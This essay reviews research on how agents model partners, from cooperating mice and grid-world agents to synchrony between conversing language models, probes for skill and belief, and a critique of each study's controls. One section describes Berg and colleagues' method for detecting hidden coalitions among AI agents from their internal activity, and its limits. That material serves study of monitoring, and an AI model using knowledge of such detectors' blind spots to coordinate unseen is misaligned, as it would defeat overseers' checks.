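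### Mice and agents that must act together

In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which neither partner could succeed alone. They used a better comparison for partner encoding and tested whether agents use the information, but they did not measure shared subspaces. The study comes from the same UCLA group as the grid-world experiments, so it is not an independent replication.

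Two mice occupied neighbouring compartments separated by a transparent, perforated divider. To get water, both had to poke their noses into a port within a set time of each other. The researchers shortened this window from 3 seconds to 1.5 and then 0.75 over 30 daily sessions. They estimated the success rate expected by chance by shuffling one mouse's sequence of pokes. After training, 76 per cent of the 38 pairs performed above chance. The mice learned to approach the partner's side, to wait for a late partner, and to bring their noses together at the divider before poking.

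An opaque divider reduced successful coordination, so the mice were not relying on timing alone. In another control, one mouse could earn water by itself while the second had to match it. The second mouse did no better than chance, which suggests that copying a partner is not enough and both mice have to adjust. Mutual adjustment still does not require either mouse to model what the other wants, because the two will succeed if each waits until it sees or touches the other at the port.

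The researchers recorded 12,798 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain involved in social decisions. Some neurons tracked the mouse's own distance from the port and others tracked its partner's. With the opaque divider in place, the fraction of neurons that tracked the partner fell by 76 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for neurons that tracked the mouse itself. Mice with more neurons that tracked the partner cooperated better, although the relationship was weak (R² = 0.18).

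Partner encoding was stronger just before successful pokes than while the mice drank. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the brain represents the partner more strongly when a decision depends on the partner. The difference could also arise because the mice had more information about each other before poking. The divider's perforated section was near the poke ports, so the mice could touch and smell each other there but not at the water ports on the opposite side.

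Silencing the region impaired cooperation. When the researchers inhibited its neurons with a drug, the mice made fewer successful pokes and spent less time approaching, waiting and interacting. Their movement in an open arena and their general preference for company did not change. Silencing the neurons with light for one second before a poke lowered the success rate, while silencing them afterwards did not affect the next trials. The region is therefore involved in coordinating the pokes. But the researchers silenced many kinds of neurons, and they acknowledge that this does not establish the role of any particular representation.

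Artificial agents allowed a more selective test. Two agents moved around an 8-by-8 grid that a barrier divided into halves, each with a poke port and a water port. These ports moved to new random tiles after every successful trial, so the agents could not succeed by repeating a fixed route. The reward was

Reward = 4 × correct trials − 0.5 × missed pokes − 0.1 × other steps

A trial was correct if both agents poked within two steps of each other and then drank. If an agent is one step from its port and its partner is five steps away, the agent loses 0.5 points by poking immediately. It loses little by waiting, because the trial cannot succeed until the partner arrives. The agent can earn nearly all the available reward by comparing the two distances and moving in when they are similar, without estimating its partner's beliefs or skill.

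The agents learned to do this, pausing or stepping back when the partner was farther from its port, and agents that did so more consistently tended to perform better. Their networks also estimated future reward. When a partner poked, this estimate rose if the agent was one or two steps from its own port. If the agent was three or more steps away, too far to respond in time, the estimate was indistinguishable from that of agents that had not learned to cooperate. The network had evidently combined the partner's action with the agent's distance from its own port.

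The comparison agents came from an earlier phase of training, in which each agent earned reward independently. Unlike the non-social agents in the grid world, they received the partner's position throughout. Removing it did not affect their performance, so they had not learned to depend on it. The researchers applied L2 regularization only to the recurrent weights, so it did not directly shrink the weights on the partner's position. Still, the partner's position explained less of these agents' activity than it did after they learned to cooperate. This is good evidence that a task can strengthen partner encoding even when the available information stays the same. But the agents had also had more training by then. A fully matched comparison would give another group the same extra training without any need to cooperate.

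Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the agents used this information. They identified "hold" units, which were more active when the agent was near its port and its partner was far away, and "proceed" units, which were more active when both were close. They removed up to 40 units at a time by setting them to zero. Removing proceed units cut the number of pokes by 73 per cent. Removing hold units hardly changed the number of pokes but caused more of them to miss, as if the agents could no longer wait. Removing other units that accounted for a similar amount of variance had little effect.

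These specific effects are more persuasive than a general drop in performance would be. They show that the agents use information about their position relative to their partner's. But the researchers defined both kinds of unit by visible distances, so the experiment demonstrates functional partner encoding, not partner modelling.

*Learning to work with others*, a UCLA dissertation that uses the same poking task, describes a network designed to make such information easier to separate. It has two attention heads, which select which parts of the input to process. During training, one head came to focus on the partner and the other on the surroundings. These agents coped better with new social situations than agents with one head. The specialisation makes it more obvious where to look for a partner model, though the head that focuses on the partner may only be tracking the partner's location.

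Jiang and colleagues also trained their agents with a changing pool of partners, after which the agents could cooperate with partners they had never met. The agents may quickly estimate a new partner's habits, or they may follow a rule that works with any similar agent. Their performance over the first few trials with a new partner would help distinguish these explanations. An agent that learns about its partner should improve over those trials, especially if the partner is unusually slow or often pokes too early, while an agent with a fixed rule should do about equally well throughout.

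The poking task already has a hidden goal that varies. Each agent's input includes both poke ports but only its own water port, so an agent does not know where its partner will go to drink. Researchers could test whether the agent's activity predicts that destination better than the partner's position and latest movements do. A negative result would mean little, because the agents gain almost nothing from knowing where their partners drink. Rewarding them extra for reaching the water at the same time would give them a reason to infer their partners' destinations.

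## Language models in conversation

Two language models in conversation receive almost the same input, because each prompt contains all the earlier messages. For example, if the models take turns, the first model's prompt contains four earlier messages when it writes its third message. The second model's prompt then contains those four messages and the new one.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues set their conversations in Sotopia, a simulated social world in which language models play characters with personalities, secrets and goals. The characters' prompts differ only in the newest message and a private section. In one scenario, two characters haggle over a leather loveseat advertised at $50. The buyer's target price is $46 and the seller's is $26.50, and neither prompt reveals the other character's target. Modelling the other character would be useful, because a buyer that worked out how low the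 seller would go could pay nearly $20 less than its target.

### Which turns SyncR² compares

The study covered six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, three from the Mistral family and three from the Llama family. Pairing every model with itself and with each of the others gives 21 pairs, six within each family and nine across families. Each pair acted out 450 interactions three times, with a limit of eight turns. The researchers then fitted the ridge regressions described earlier to 6,500 samples per pair.

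In every round, agent A speaks first and agent B replies. The regression from A to B pairs A's hidden state just before its message with B's state just before its reply in the same round. The regression from B to A pairs B's state in one round with A's state in the next. Both regressions predict the next speaker's state from the current speaker's, and the next speaker's prompt contains exactly one message that the current speaker's prompt lacked.

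The first speaker's hidden state influences the message it is about to write, and that message influences its partner's hidden state. This doesn't require the first speaker to model its partner. Similarly, a newsreader's brain activity might predict a listener's, even though the newsreader knows nothing about the listener.

To combine the layers into one score, the researchers find the layer m of B that each layer l of A predicts best, and replace negative results with zero:

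r(l) = max(0, maxₘ R²(l → m))

SyncR²(A → B) = [r(1) + … + r(L)] / L

SyncR²(A, B) = [SyncR²(A → B) + SyncR²(B → A)] / 2

If A had three layers whose best R² values were 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, its score for predicting B would be 0.9/3 = 0.3, with the negative value counted as zero. Among the real models, Llama-3-8B scored 0.75 when paired with a copy of itself, and Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 0.46. Llama paired with Mistral scored 0.55, higher than the two identical Mistrals, so SyncR² does not simply measure how similar two networks are.

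Replacing negative values with zero has a large effect. Without this step, the scores of some pairs fell below −30, which means that the squared errors were more than 30 times as large as those from guessing the average. Such errors are a sign of overfitting. An idealised calculation shows why they are likely. Suppose a regression has 4,096 normally distributed predictors, 5,200 training samples and a negligible penalty. If the predictors could account for a share ρ of the variance given unlimited data, the expected score on new data is

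R² ≈ 1 − 4.7 × (1 − ρ)

where 4.7 is 1 + 4,096/(5,200 − 4,096 − 1). A true share of 90 per cent gives an R² of 0.53, and a share of 80 per cent gives only 0.06. Below about 79 per cent, the score is negative and the researchers would count it as zero. The effect on real hidden states is probably milder, because the penalty restrains the weights and a pilot test found little improvement beyond 6,500 samples. Even so, a modest loss of predictable variance could look like a collapse in synchrony, and a score of zero does not show that two models' hidden states are unrelated.

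### What the two controls changed

The first control was the passive reader described earlier. Its prompt omitted both the instruction to play a character and the instruction to reply, so the fall in SyncR² could come from omitting either. A narrower control would tell the model to stay in character and write a diary entry about the conversation. This would keep the role-play and the preparation to write, and remove only the task of answering the partner.

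The second control, which added a delay between the paired hidden states, also reduced the proportion of text that the two models shared. In the example above, four of the five messages in the partner's prompt were also in the first model's prompt. With a delay of one round, the overlap would be four of seven, and with two rounds, four of nine. Language models generate text partly at random, so the first model's state cannot fully predict the extra messages. The score should therefore fall with delay even between two networks that only process text. Measuring the same delays between two passive readers would show how much of the decline comes from the reduced overlap.

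Nearly every test scenario also appears in the training data. The 450 interactions come from 90 scenarios, each acted out by five different pairs of characters. The researchers kept each interaction entirely in one set, but versions of the same scenario could be split between the two. With a random 80:20 split, the chance that all four other versions of a test scenario are also in the test set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

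This matters because each Sotopia scenario sets the characters' goals. The seller's target is $26.50 whichever characters are haggling. A regression could learn that a buyer's state containing "loveseat" goes with a seller's state shaped by that target. It would then predict the seller's state even if the buyer had inferred nothing. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues checked whether recurring character pairs affected the scores and found almost no effect. When no character pair appeared in both sets, the scores of three representative pairs of models changed by no more than 0.03. They did not report the same check for scenarios.

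The time-lag results suggest that recurring scenarios are not the whole explanation, because the scenario stays the same from round to round and its contribution should persist despite a delay. But it is hard to tell how large that contribution is, because negative scores were replaced with zero. Holding out whole scenarios would settle this. Drawing the seller's target at random for each conversation would be even better, because the regression could then predict target-related activity only if the conversation had revealed something about the target.

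SyncR² also increased with the closeness of the characters' relationship, from strangers to romantic partners, which resembles some findings from human couples. However, the models get information about the relationship only from the text. If romantic partners have more predictable conversations than strangers in these scenarios, the models' hidden states would also be easier to predict.

### Synchrony and social performance

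The main result is that pairs with higher SyncR² performed better socially. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the conversations on seven dimensions, including whether the characters achieved their goals, behaved believably and kept their secrets. Newer models tended to have both higher synchrony and higher grades, so the researchers tested whether general ability explained the relationship by controlling separately for scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and MuSR, which tests reasoning over long texts.

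| Group | Pairs | Correlation | Controlling for instruction following | Controlling for long-text reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within Mistral | 6 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Across families | 9 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Within Llama | 6 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe the correlations that remain as positive and significant. All are positive, but the Llama correlation (0.27) and the Mistral correlation (0.81) are not significant at the 5 per cent level. With six pairs and one control variable, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to reach that level. With nine pairs the threshold is about 0.71, so the result across families is borderline.

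Even these thresholds are too lenient, because the pairs are not independent. The six pairs within a family are all drawn from the same three models, so one unusually capable model affects half of them. The near-perfect Llama correlation may reflect little more than three models ranking in the same order on synchrony, social performance and instruction following. Comparing conversations within a single pair, as suggested earlier for standing similarity, would avoid this problem.

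### Reading a partner's emotions

In an appendix, the researchers looked for something closer to a partner model. They told two of the models to begin every turn by naming their character's emotion, from a list of eight, and the type of statement they were about to make. The partner never saw these labels, but the researchers tried to predict them from its hidden states. Their predictions of the agent's previous and next emotions were better than a baseline that always gave the average distribution, while their predictions of its next statement type were only slightly better.

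This is the study's most relevant evidence, because emotions are hidden and vary during a conversation. But each model wrote its emotion label just before its message, so the message probably expressed the emotion. A partner that reads a complaint about a stressful day can register its tone just as it registers its topic. Two characters having a pleasant chat also tend to feel similar emotions, so an agent's own emotion may predict its partner's. Better baselines would use only the latest message, or only the agent's own emotion. The most convincing result would be a correct prediction when a character hides its feelings and only its earlier behaviour reveals them.

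Zhang, Zhu and colleagues take the result as initial evidence that models may reason about each other's mental states. They say that their findings are correlations and that only interventions can show whether synchrony plays a causal role. They call the term "neural synchrony" metaphorical and warn against treating synchrony as a sign of consciousness.

### Looking for coalitions in hidden activity

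With more than two agents, researchers can ask which of them share the most activity. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, propose a method for detecting groups of AI agents before their behaviour gives them away. They first estimate the mutual information between every two agents' hidden states, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The results fill a matrix M, with zeros on the diagonal. If D is a diagonal matrix holding the sum of each row of M, the next step is to calculate

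L = I − D^(−1/2) M D^(−1/2)

and find the eigenvector of L with the second-smallest eigenvalue. Agents with positive entries in this vector form one group, and agents with negative entries form the other.

For example, four agents might form two teams, with mutual information of 0.4 between teammates and 0.1 between members of different teams. Each row of M then adds up to 0.6. The smallest eigenvalue of L is 0, and its eigenvector has four equal entries, so it doesn't separate the agents. The second-smallest eigenvalue is 0.67, and its eigenvector, (1, 1, −1, −1), separates the two teams. Average mutual information is four times as high within teams as between them. A ratio near 1 would mean that the split was meaningless.

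Berg and colleagues tested the method on 12 reinforcement-learning agents in three groups of four, with each group split into two pairs. Agents earned a reward for choosing the same action as their group and a bonus for matching their partner. The method recovered all six pairs in all five training runs and separated the groups cleanly in four of them. When two agents swapped groups during training, rewards dipped and then recovered, but the method identified the new groups in all five runs.

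The design of these agents limits what the result means. Each network received its own identity, a target shared by its group and a target shared by its sub-pair. It had no memory and no information about the other agents' actions. After training, nothing inside one agent can affect another, so the mutual information between their hidden states must come from the shared targets, though reward may have determined how strongly the networks responded to them.

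A control experiment was meant to show that the method does not respond to similar behaviour alone. The researchers trained 12 agents separately to imitate one of three fixed networks, so that members of a group agreed on 98.4 per cent of actions. They gave every agent its own random inputs and found no groups, with a ratio of 1.01. But separate networks that receive independent inputs have independent hidden states, so no valid measure could have found groups. When the agents received the same inputs, the method did find the groups, although the agents had never interacted. A fair comparison would give agents in both experiments shared targets and reward only one set of agents for coordinating.

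Berg and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information cannot distinguish interaction from common input, and they recommend the method for flagging cases for closer study. It could serve that purpose well, since an unexpected group might reveal that some agents have access to a data source that others lack. An inspector would want to know this even if none of the agents modelled another.

They tested a single small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by giving it short texts about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave and treating its hidden states at the four names as four agents. When the text described two teams, the method recovered them in all five sets of prompts. It also recovered them when the text only described who worked with whom, without mentioning teams. When team labels conflicted with the described interactions, the method grouped the names by label.

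These "agents" are four positions in one network reading one text. The network passes information from earlier words to later ones, so the hidden states at those positions would be related anyway. Teammates' names also tend to appear close together, as in "Alice and Bob", and the researchers randomised which team came first but not how close teammates' names were. The results suggest that a model can represent relationships between people it reads about, which would be useful for modelling a partner. They provide no evidence about shared activity between separate models.

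### Do partners develop their own vocabulary?

Conversation leaves a record, so researchers can also look for signs of partner modelling in the words people or agents use. People who repeatedly describe the same odd shape to each other soon replace the long description with a nickname. They understand the nickname because of what they have said before, and it may mean nothing to anyone else.

In the experiment with abstract shapes mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 human pairs. They measured the share of turns that contained at least one expression both partners used. For agents, the average was 97.9 per cent in real pairs and 98.2 per cent in pseudo-pairs. For humans, it was about 20 per cent in real pairs, and the odds of a turn containing a shared expression were nearly seven times as high as in pseudo-pairs.

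But the agents' scores had almost no room to rise. Their turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with 7 for humans, and a long description will nearly always contain something that the partner has also written. If each token had a 6.5 per cent chance of belonging to a shared expression, the probability that a turn contained at least one such token would be 98.1 per cent for a turn of 59 tokens and 38 per cent for a turn of 7. If knowing the partner raised the chance per token by half, to 9.75 per cent, the probability would rise from 38 to 51 per cent for turns of human length, but only from 98.1 to 99.8 per cent for turns of agent length.

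Other measures are less vulnerable to this problem. Towards the end of a session, humans used only about 30 per cent as many content words per round as at the start, while agents still used about 90 per cent. Humans also came to need fewer turns to identify a shape, but agents needed about two throughout. Real pairs of agents did reuse slightly more shared vocabulary than pseudo-pairs in the middle rounds. The agents also had fewer opportunities to develop nicknames, because a session ended as soon as an agent revealed a shape's label. Each shape therefore came up 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for humans.

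In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion about the same model. Pairs described 10 shapes five times each and learned after every attempt whether it had succeeded. Pairs of GPT-5 agents were right 56 per cent of the time in the first block of 10 and 99 per cent by the fourth. Humans paired with GPT-5 started at about the same level but reached only about 70 per cent. The researchers argue that the agents must have built conventions during the game, because two copies of a model that merely shared a way of describing things would have succeeded from the start.

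That reasoning is good evidence that the history of the game matters, but it does not show that the history has to be with a particular partner, because the study reports no pseudo-pairs. After 40 rounds of feedback, an agent may have learned which details distinguish the 10 shapes, which would help it with any copy of GPT-5. Swapping partners between two games before the last block would test this. Accuracy would stay at 99 per cent if the agents had become better at the task, and fall if they had relied on wording from their own game.

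Even if the descriptions got shorter, that would not show that the agents model each other. Both agents have the whole conversation in their prompts, so the describer can reuse a description that worked earlier, and the guesser can look up which shape it referred to. Modelling would require the describer to adapt to what its current partner knows. For example, it might return to the long description for a new partner without first trying the nickname.

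### Groups that exchange no messages

If the transcript produces most of the shared activity, removing it should remove most of the coordination. Liu (2026), in *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, found something like this with five GPT-4o agents. Each agent's answers changed less from round to round when its prompt included its own previous answer and the average of the others' answers. The effect disappeared as soon as the prompt no longer included that information. Liu notes that seeing its own previous answer could by itself make an agent more consistent, so the others' influence may be smaller than it appears.

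*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests agents that cannot talk to each other. Ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents do not know how many others there are or what they guess. After each round, all of them learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Identical agents do badly because when all ten make the same guess, the total is always a multiple of ten. If they all guess 25, for example, it is 250. To hit any other target, the agents have to behave differently from each other.

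This kind of coordination need not produce shared directions. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and an outcome depends on whether the coins match. Neither coin alone carries any information about the outcome, but together they determine it completely. The coins are uncorrelated, so PLSC would find nothing. *Partial information decomposition* is a method for describing such cases. It divides the information that two sources have about an outcome into four parts:

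total = redundancy + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergy

In the coin example, the entire bit is synergy, which is information available only from both sources together. If the second coin always copied the first and the outcome was heads or tails, the entire bit would be redundancy. Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can provide only redundant information. Agents could therefore have a large shared subspace without having any complementary roles.

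Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. Some agents received only the rules. Others also received a persona, such as a quantum engineer who likes classical music. A third set received personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess. One of the tests asks whether the group's total error V predicts the next error better than the individual guesses do:

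score = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(X₁₀,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)]

A positive score is supposed to indicate synergy, but shared feedback can produce one without any coordination. For example, ten agents might make guesses that vary independently, with all of them going lower after "too high" and higher after "too low". If they always overshoot, the direction of the next error can be predicted from the current one, which gives one bit of information. Each agent's guess matches the direction of the total about 60 per cent of the time, which gives only about 0.03 bits. The score is then 1 − 10 × 0.03, or about 0.7 bits, although no agent has taken any other into account.

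The null distributions therefore matter a great deal. Riedl used two kinds of shuffled data:

- **Shuffling agents within a round:** This keeps the group's total but breaks any lasting roles, such as one agent always guessing low.
- **Shuffling short blocks of rounds:** This breaks the order of events. The agents' guesses move together, so their alignment within a round survives.

The imaginary group above would pass the second test, because shuffling the rounds breaks the link between feedback and response. In a stricter test, Riedl compared the groups with simulated agents that search for the number by repeatedly halving the range, without coordinating. In one version of this analysis, only the groups told to think about others showed more synergy than the comparison predicted (p = 0.025). But when Riedl removed a simple time trend instead, the other two conditions passed and this one failed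 (p = 0.991). Riedl attributes the reversal to sparse data. Because the results are so sensitive to the method, the evidence for complementary roles is suggestive at best. Adding independent noise to the simulated agents would make them more like real ones.

The instruction had a clearer effect on another measure. The guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error only in groups told to think about others. However, success rates did not differ significantly between conditions. The agents also mentioned the others in their written reasoning, and one predicted that clever companions would "flank me with 8 and 10". This is an explicit estimate of hidden choices, but the agent had no information about any particular companion and was describing what a sensible player would do.

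Agents running Qwen3, a reasoning model, struggled to model each other under these conditions. Some noticed that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, and got stuck in loops because no whole number lies between them. Others recognised that the other players must have changed their guesses but had no way to find out how. Some decided to treat everyone else as constant, which made the problem manageable but meant they no longer modelled the other players.

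Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, show that agents can coordinate without being told that others exist. Four agents shared a small store of named values, which each agent's prompt described as its own workspace. Two of the agents each held half of a calculation. In one case, the first could work out that its half was 34, the second that its half was 39, and both had to report the product, 1,326. Both agents succeeded in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and in 47 of 50 in a second, independently built version. When each agent had a private store with the same commands, they succeeded in none.

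The private store is a clean control because it cuts the channel between the agents without changing their instructions. Removing the prompt's instruction to check the workspace again before submitting an answer had a similarly large effect. The number of runs in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50, because the agents looked at the store only once, before their partners had written anything.

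Abrahamsson and colleagues also distinguish reading another agent's entry from being influenced by it. In one run, two agents with unrelated problems happened to save their answers under the same name. One agent read the other's answer, 77, judged it incorrect and submitted its own answer, 52. Information had passed between them without affecting the result. The successful pairs used what they read, but each agent only needed to find a value with the right name and could have mistaken it for its own note.

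## Looking for a partner model inside a single agent

Researchers can also look for a partner model without recording the partner. They vary a hidden property of the partner between interactions and test whether they can read it from the other agent's internal activity. In the grid world, the property could be whether the explorer is bold or timid.

Earlier work used a separate network to model agents. In 2018 Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced ToMnet, which observes other agents and learns to predict their behaviour. According to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), ToMnet's predictions can improve after only a few steps of a new agent's behaviour, and it can infer that an agent has a false belief. These results show that a network trained to find an agent's hidden properties can infer them from behaviour. An agent working on its own task may never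 infer them.

### What a probe needs

A probe is usually a linear classifier. For the explorer's type, it could take the form

P(bold) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the chaser's hidden activity. The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples and leaves the chaser's own network unchanged. The probe then has to classify new examples, preferably from explorers that were not in its training data. Otherwise it may learn to recognise each explorer by some quirk, such as a habit of starting to the left, and simply attach the right label.

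Even an accurate probe may be doing the inference itself. Suppose the chaser only stores the explorer's last ten moves, in ten units that each hold +1 for a bold move and −1 for a timid one. As before, each bold move multiplies the odds that the explorer is bold by four, and each timid move divides them by four. Starting from even odds,

log(odds of bold) = log 4 × (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₀)

The best possible estimate of the explorer's type is a weighted sum of the ten units, which is what a linear probe computes. The probe would therefore return that estimate even though the chaser remembered only the explorer's moves.

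Researchers therefore need a second probe as a baseline, trained to read the same property from the raw observations. If it does equally well, the first probe's success is not evidence that the chaser formed an estimate. The two probes must be equally simple, because a powerful enough classifier could extract from the full history of observations anything that a deterministic network had computed from it. A linear probe that succeeds on hidden activity but fails on the observations shows that the network has transformed the evidence into a more accessible form.

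The last requirement is to test whether the agent uses the information. Researchers often do this by adding a direction to the agent's activity, which is called steering, and checking whether its behaviour changes as expected.

### Cooks with partners of different speeds

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, looked for partner models in agents with no component designed to model partners. The agents played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and make as many soups as they can. The researchers gave each partner one speed for preparing ingredients and another for serving by making it wait between actions, for 1 to 9 steps in training. The agent under study couldn't observe these speeds directly, but it could use an extra action to set its partner's job. It had a general-purpose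 recurrent network with 128 units and earned reward for delivering soup, plus some reward early in training for the steps leading up to delivery.

Agents trained with many partners made more soup with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with one partner or agents without memory. They also tended to give each partner the job that partner did faster. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict each partner's speeds from the agents' activity, using 46 partners and five kitchen layouts. At the start of an episode the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent gained experience with its partner.

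Whether the agent could act on the information seemed to matter. The probes did much worse on agents that had trained with the full range of partners but could not assign jobs. The agent's own speed, set to a wait of 2 steps in the main experiments, also mattered. Faster agents settled on a strategy that ignored the partner's abilities, while slower ones struggled to learn an effective strategy.

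The comparison with agents that could not assign jobs may be somewhat unfair. Their partners seem to have done one job for the first half of the session and the other for the rest, so these agents had no evidence about their partner's speed at the second job until halfway through. That alone would make probes do worse on these agents. Comparing only the last part of each session would reduce the problem.

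A larger difficulty is that probes could also read partner speeds from the activity of agents trained with a single partner, and more accurately than from the agents that could not assign jobs. An agent that has met only one partner has no reason to learn to estimate speed. Its activity probably reflects recent events, such as how quickly ingredients reach the pot, and a probe can infer the speed from those. Mon-Williams and colleagues had no baseline from raw observations to measure this effect. The best evidence of learned modelling is therefore how much more accurate the probes were for agents trained with many partners than for agents trained with one.

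The researchers also trained the probes on every partner, using 16 episodes from each and testing on the other 4. A linear probe on 128 units can fit any labels to 46 points unless the points line up in an unusual way. If each partner produced a distinctive pattern in the agent's activity, the probe could have matched patterns to speeds without finding a direction that represents speed. Training on 36 partners and testing on the other 10 would rule this out.

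A second experiment replaced each agent's partner halfway through an episode. The first partner was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, and the new one was the opposite. Soup production fell and then recovered, and the agents moved their new partners mostly to serving. The agents' hidden activity also shifted towards the pattern seen in episodes where they had that kind of partner from the start. This is good evidence that the agents adapt to a partner's abilities. But an agent could also adapt by following a rule such as "send the partner to the other job if soup is piling up", which requires no estimate of the partner's speed.

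Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest an experiment that could help decide between these explanations. An agent would start with the memory it had at the end of an earlier episode with the same partner. If that memory contains an estimate of the partner's speeds, the agent should assign jobs well from the first step. A memory from an episode with the opposite kind of partner should make it assign jobs badly.

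They also trained "blind" agents, which saw only their own square and what they were holding. Here the partners differed in how often they acted at random. Blind agents trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. The researchers describe this as partner modelling, but a strategy that works reasonably well with both good and bad partners could produce the same advantage.

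*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) uses a different criterion in the same game. It treats an agent's accuracy in predicting its partner's next move as a proxy for a partner model. In its example, the agent has to predict that the partner will put an onion in the pot. Any cook holding an onion next to a pot is likely to do that, so the accuracy would be stronger evidence of a partner model if it exceeded that of a predictor that sees only the current scene.

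### Skill in chess

Online chess players have Elo ratings, which can be used to test whether a model represents a player's strength. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on the written moves of 16 million games. The models learned only to predict the next character and never received the ratings. A linear probe then classified the player with the white pieces as rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5 per cent of the time for the larger model, compared with 69.3 per cent for a network of the same size with random weights.

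The random network is a useful baseline because it shows how much a probe can extract from the moves after they pass through an untrained network. A tougher baseline would use simple features of the game, such as the number of pieces a player loses for nothing, since these may reveal a weak player fairly well.

Karvonen also tested whether the model uses the information. He computed one skill direction by subtracting the model's average activity in low-rated games from its average activity in high-rated ones, and derived a second from the probe. Adding one of these directions to the larger model's activity raised its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent, and subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9 per cent. The gain was much bigger in games that began with 20 random moves, where the win rate rose from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. One explanation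 is that the model takes the random moves as a sign of weak players and continues in the same style.

The model evidently estimates the players' skill and uses the estimate to choose moves. But this is not quite partner modelling, because the estimate affects how well the model itself plays. A player that modelled its opponent would respond to the opponent's weakness, for instance by setting traps that only a beginner would fall into. Opponents in online games also tend to have similar ratings, so a probe for White's skill may partly measure Black's. Testing the probe on games between a strong player and a weak one would distinguish the two.

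Some chess networks, such as Maia-2, receive the skill level as an input, so a probe that recovered it would show very little. *Playing Dumb* (2026) therefore keeps the board positions fixed, varies the skill setting across 11 levels, and tests how accurately probes can read chess concepts from the network at each level. The same design would suit an inferred partner model if the partner's earlier moves were varied instead of the skill setting.

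### What characters in a story believe

Beliefs are harder to probe for than skill, because a belief can be false. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used short stories in which a character either sees or misses an important change. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Each story ends with a statement, in this case about what the pitcher contains. The researchers trained one set of probes to detect whether the statement was true and another to detect whether the character would believe it.

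The second task is hard for a linear probe. Noor believes the statement that names almond milk if she saw the swap, and the one that names oat milk if she missed it. The answer therefore depends on both what she saw and which milk the statement names, and no weighted sum of the two gives the right answer in all four cases. A probe can succeed only if the model has already combined them. In Mistral-7B, probes on most of the attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words, did no better than chance, but probes on a group in the middle layers were more than 80 per cent accurate.

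Steering had mixed results. The most effective direction separated stories in which the character believed something false from the other stories. Adding it raised Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 33 to 66 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs from 95 to 85 per cent. Random directions had almost no effect. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47 to 74 per cent, but the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose only from 37 to 38 per cent. The steering may have worked partly by making the models more likely to treat any character as mistaken.

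*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 12 models. Probes for the character's belief reached about 80 per cent accuracy in Llama-2-13B but only about 60 per cent in Pythia-12B, which was trained on much less data. Probes for the true state of the world reached 95 per cent even in a model with 70 million parameters. The belief probes were also more sensitive to wording. Adding ten random tokens made them less accurate, and specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story surprisingly did too. The probes for the true state of the world remained accurate throughout.

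The researchers shuffled the labels to check for spurious correlations, and accuracy fell to chance. But when the test labels are random too, no probe can be expected to beat chance on unseen stories, whatever the hidden activity contains. The control therefore doesn't show whether the probe had picked up a belief or a telltale word, since shuffling breaks the label's link to both. The sensitivity to wording is more informative, because a stable estimate of what Noor believes should stay the same when ten irrelevant tokens are added.

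*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes the probe results to mean that these models keep a character's perspective apart from their own. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) suggests how they may do so. It analyses how a 70-billion-parameter Llama model tracks the beliefs of two characters who may not see each other's actions. The model infers a character's belief by looking back at the action that character observed.

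In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". They found a small subspace that holds a colour, then copied its contents from one example into another. The copied colour changed the model's answers about reality as strongly as its answers about Anna's belief. A separate subspace, active at the point of the question, determined which of the two the model reported. The results held in three families of models.

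A probe that reads "blue" from the first subspace has therefore not found anything specific to Anna. Steele and colleagues also conclude that the model rereads the colour from the text when a question calls for it, rather than keeping it in a dedicated store. A probe applied before the question could then miss a belief that the model can work out. In conversation, a probe may similarly miss a partner's goal if the model infers it only at the word where the goal affects its reply.

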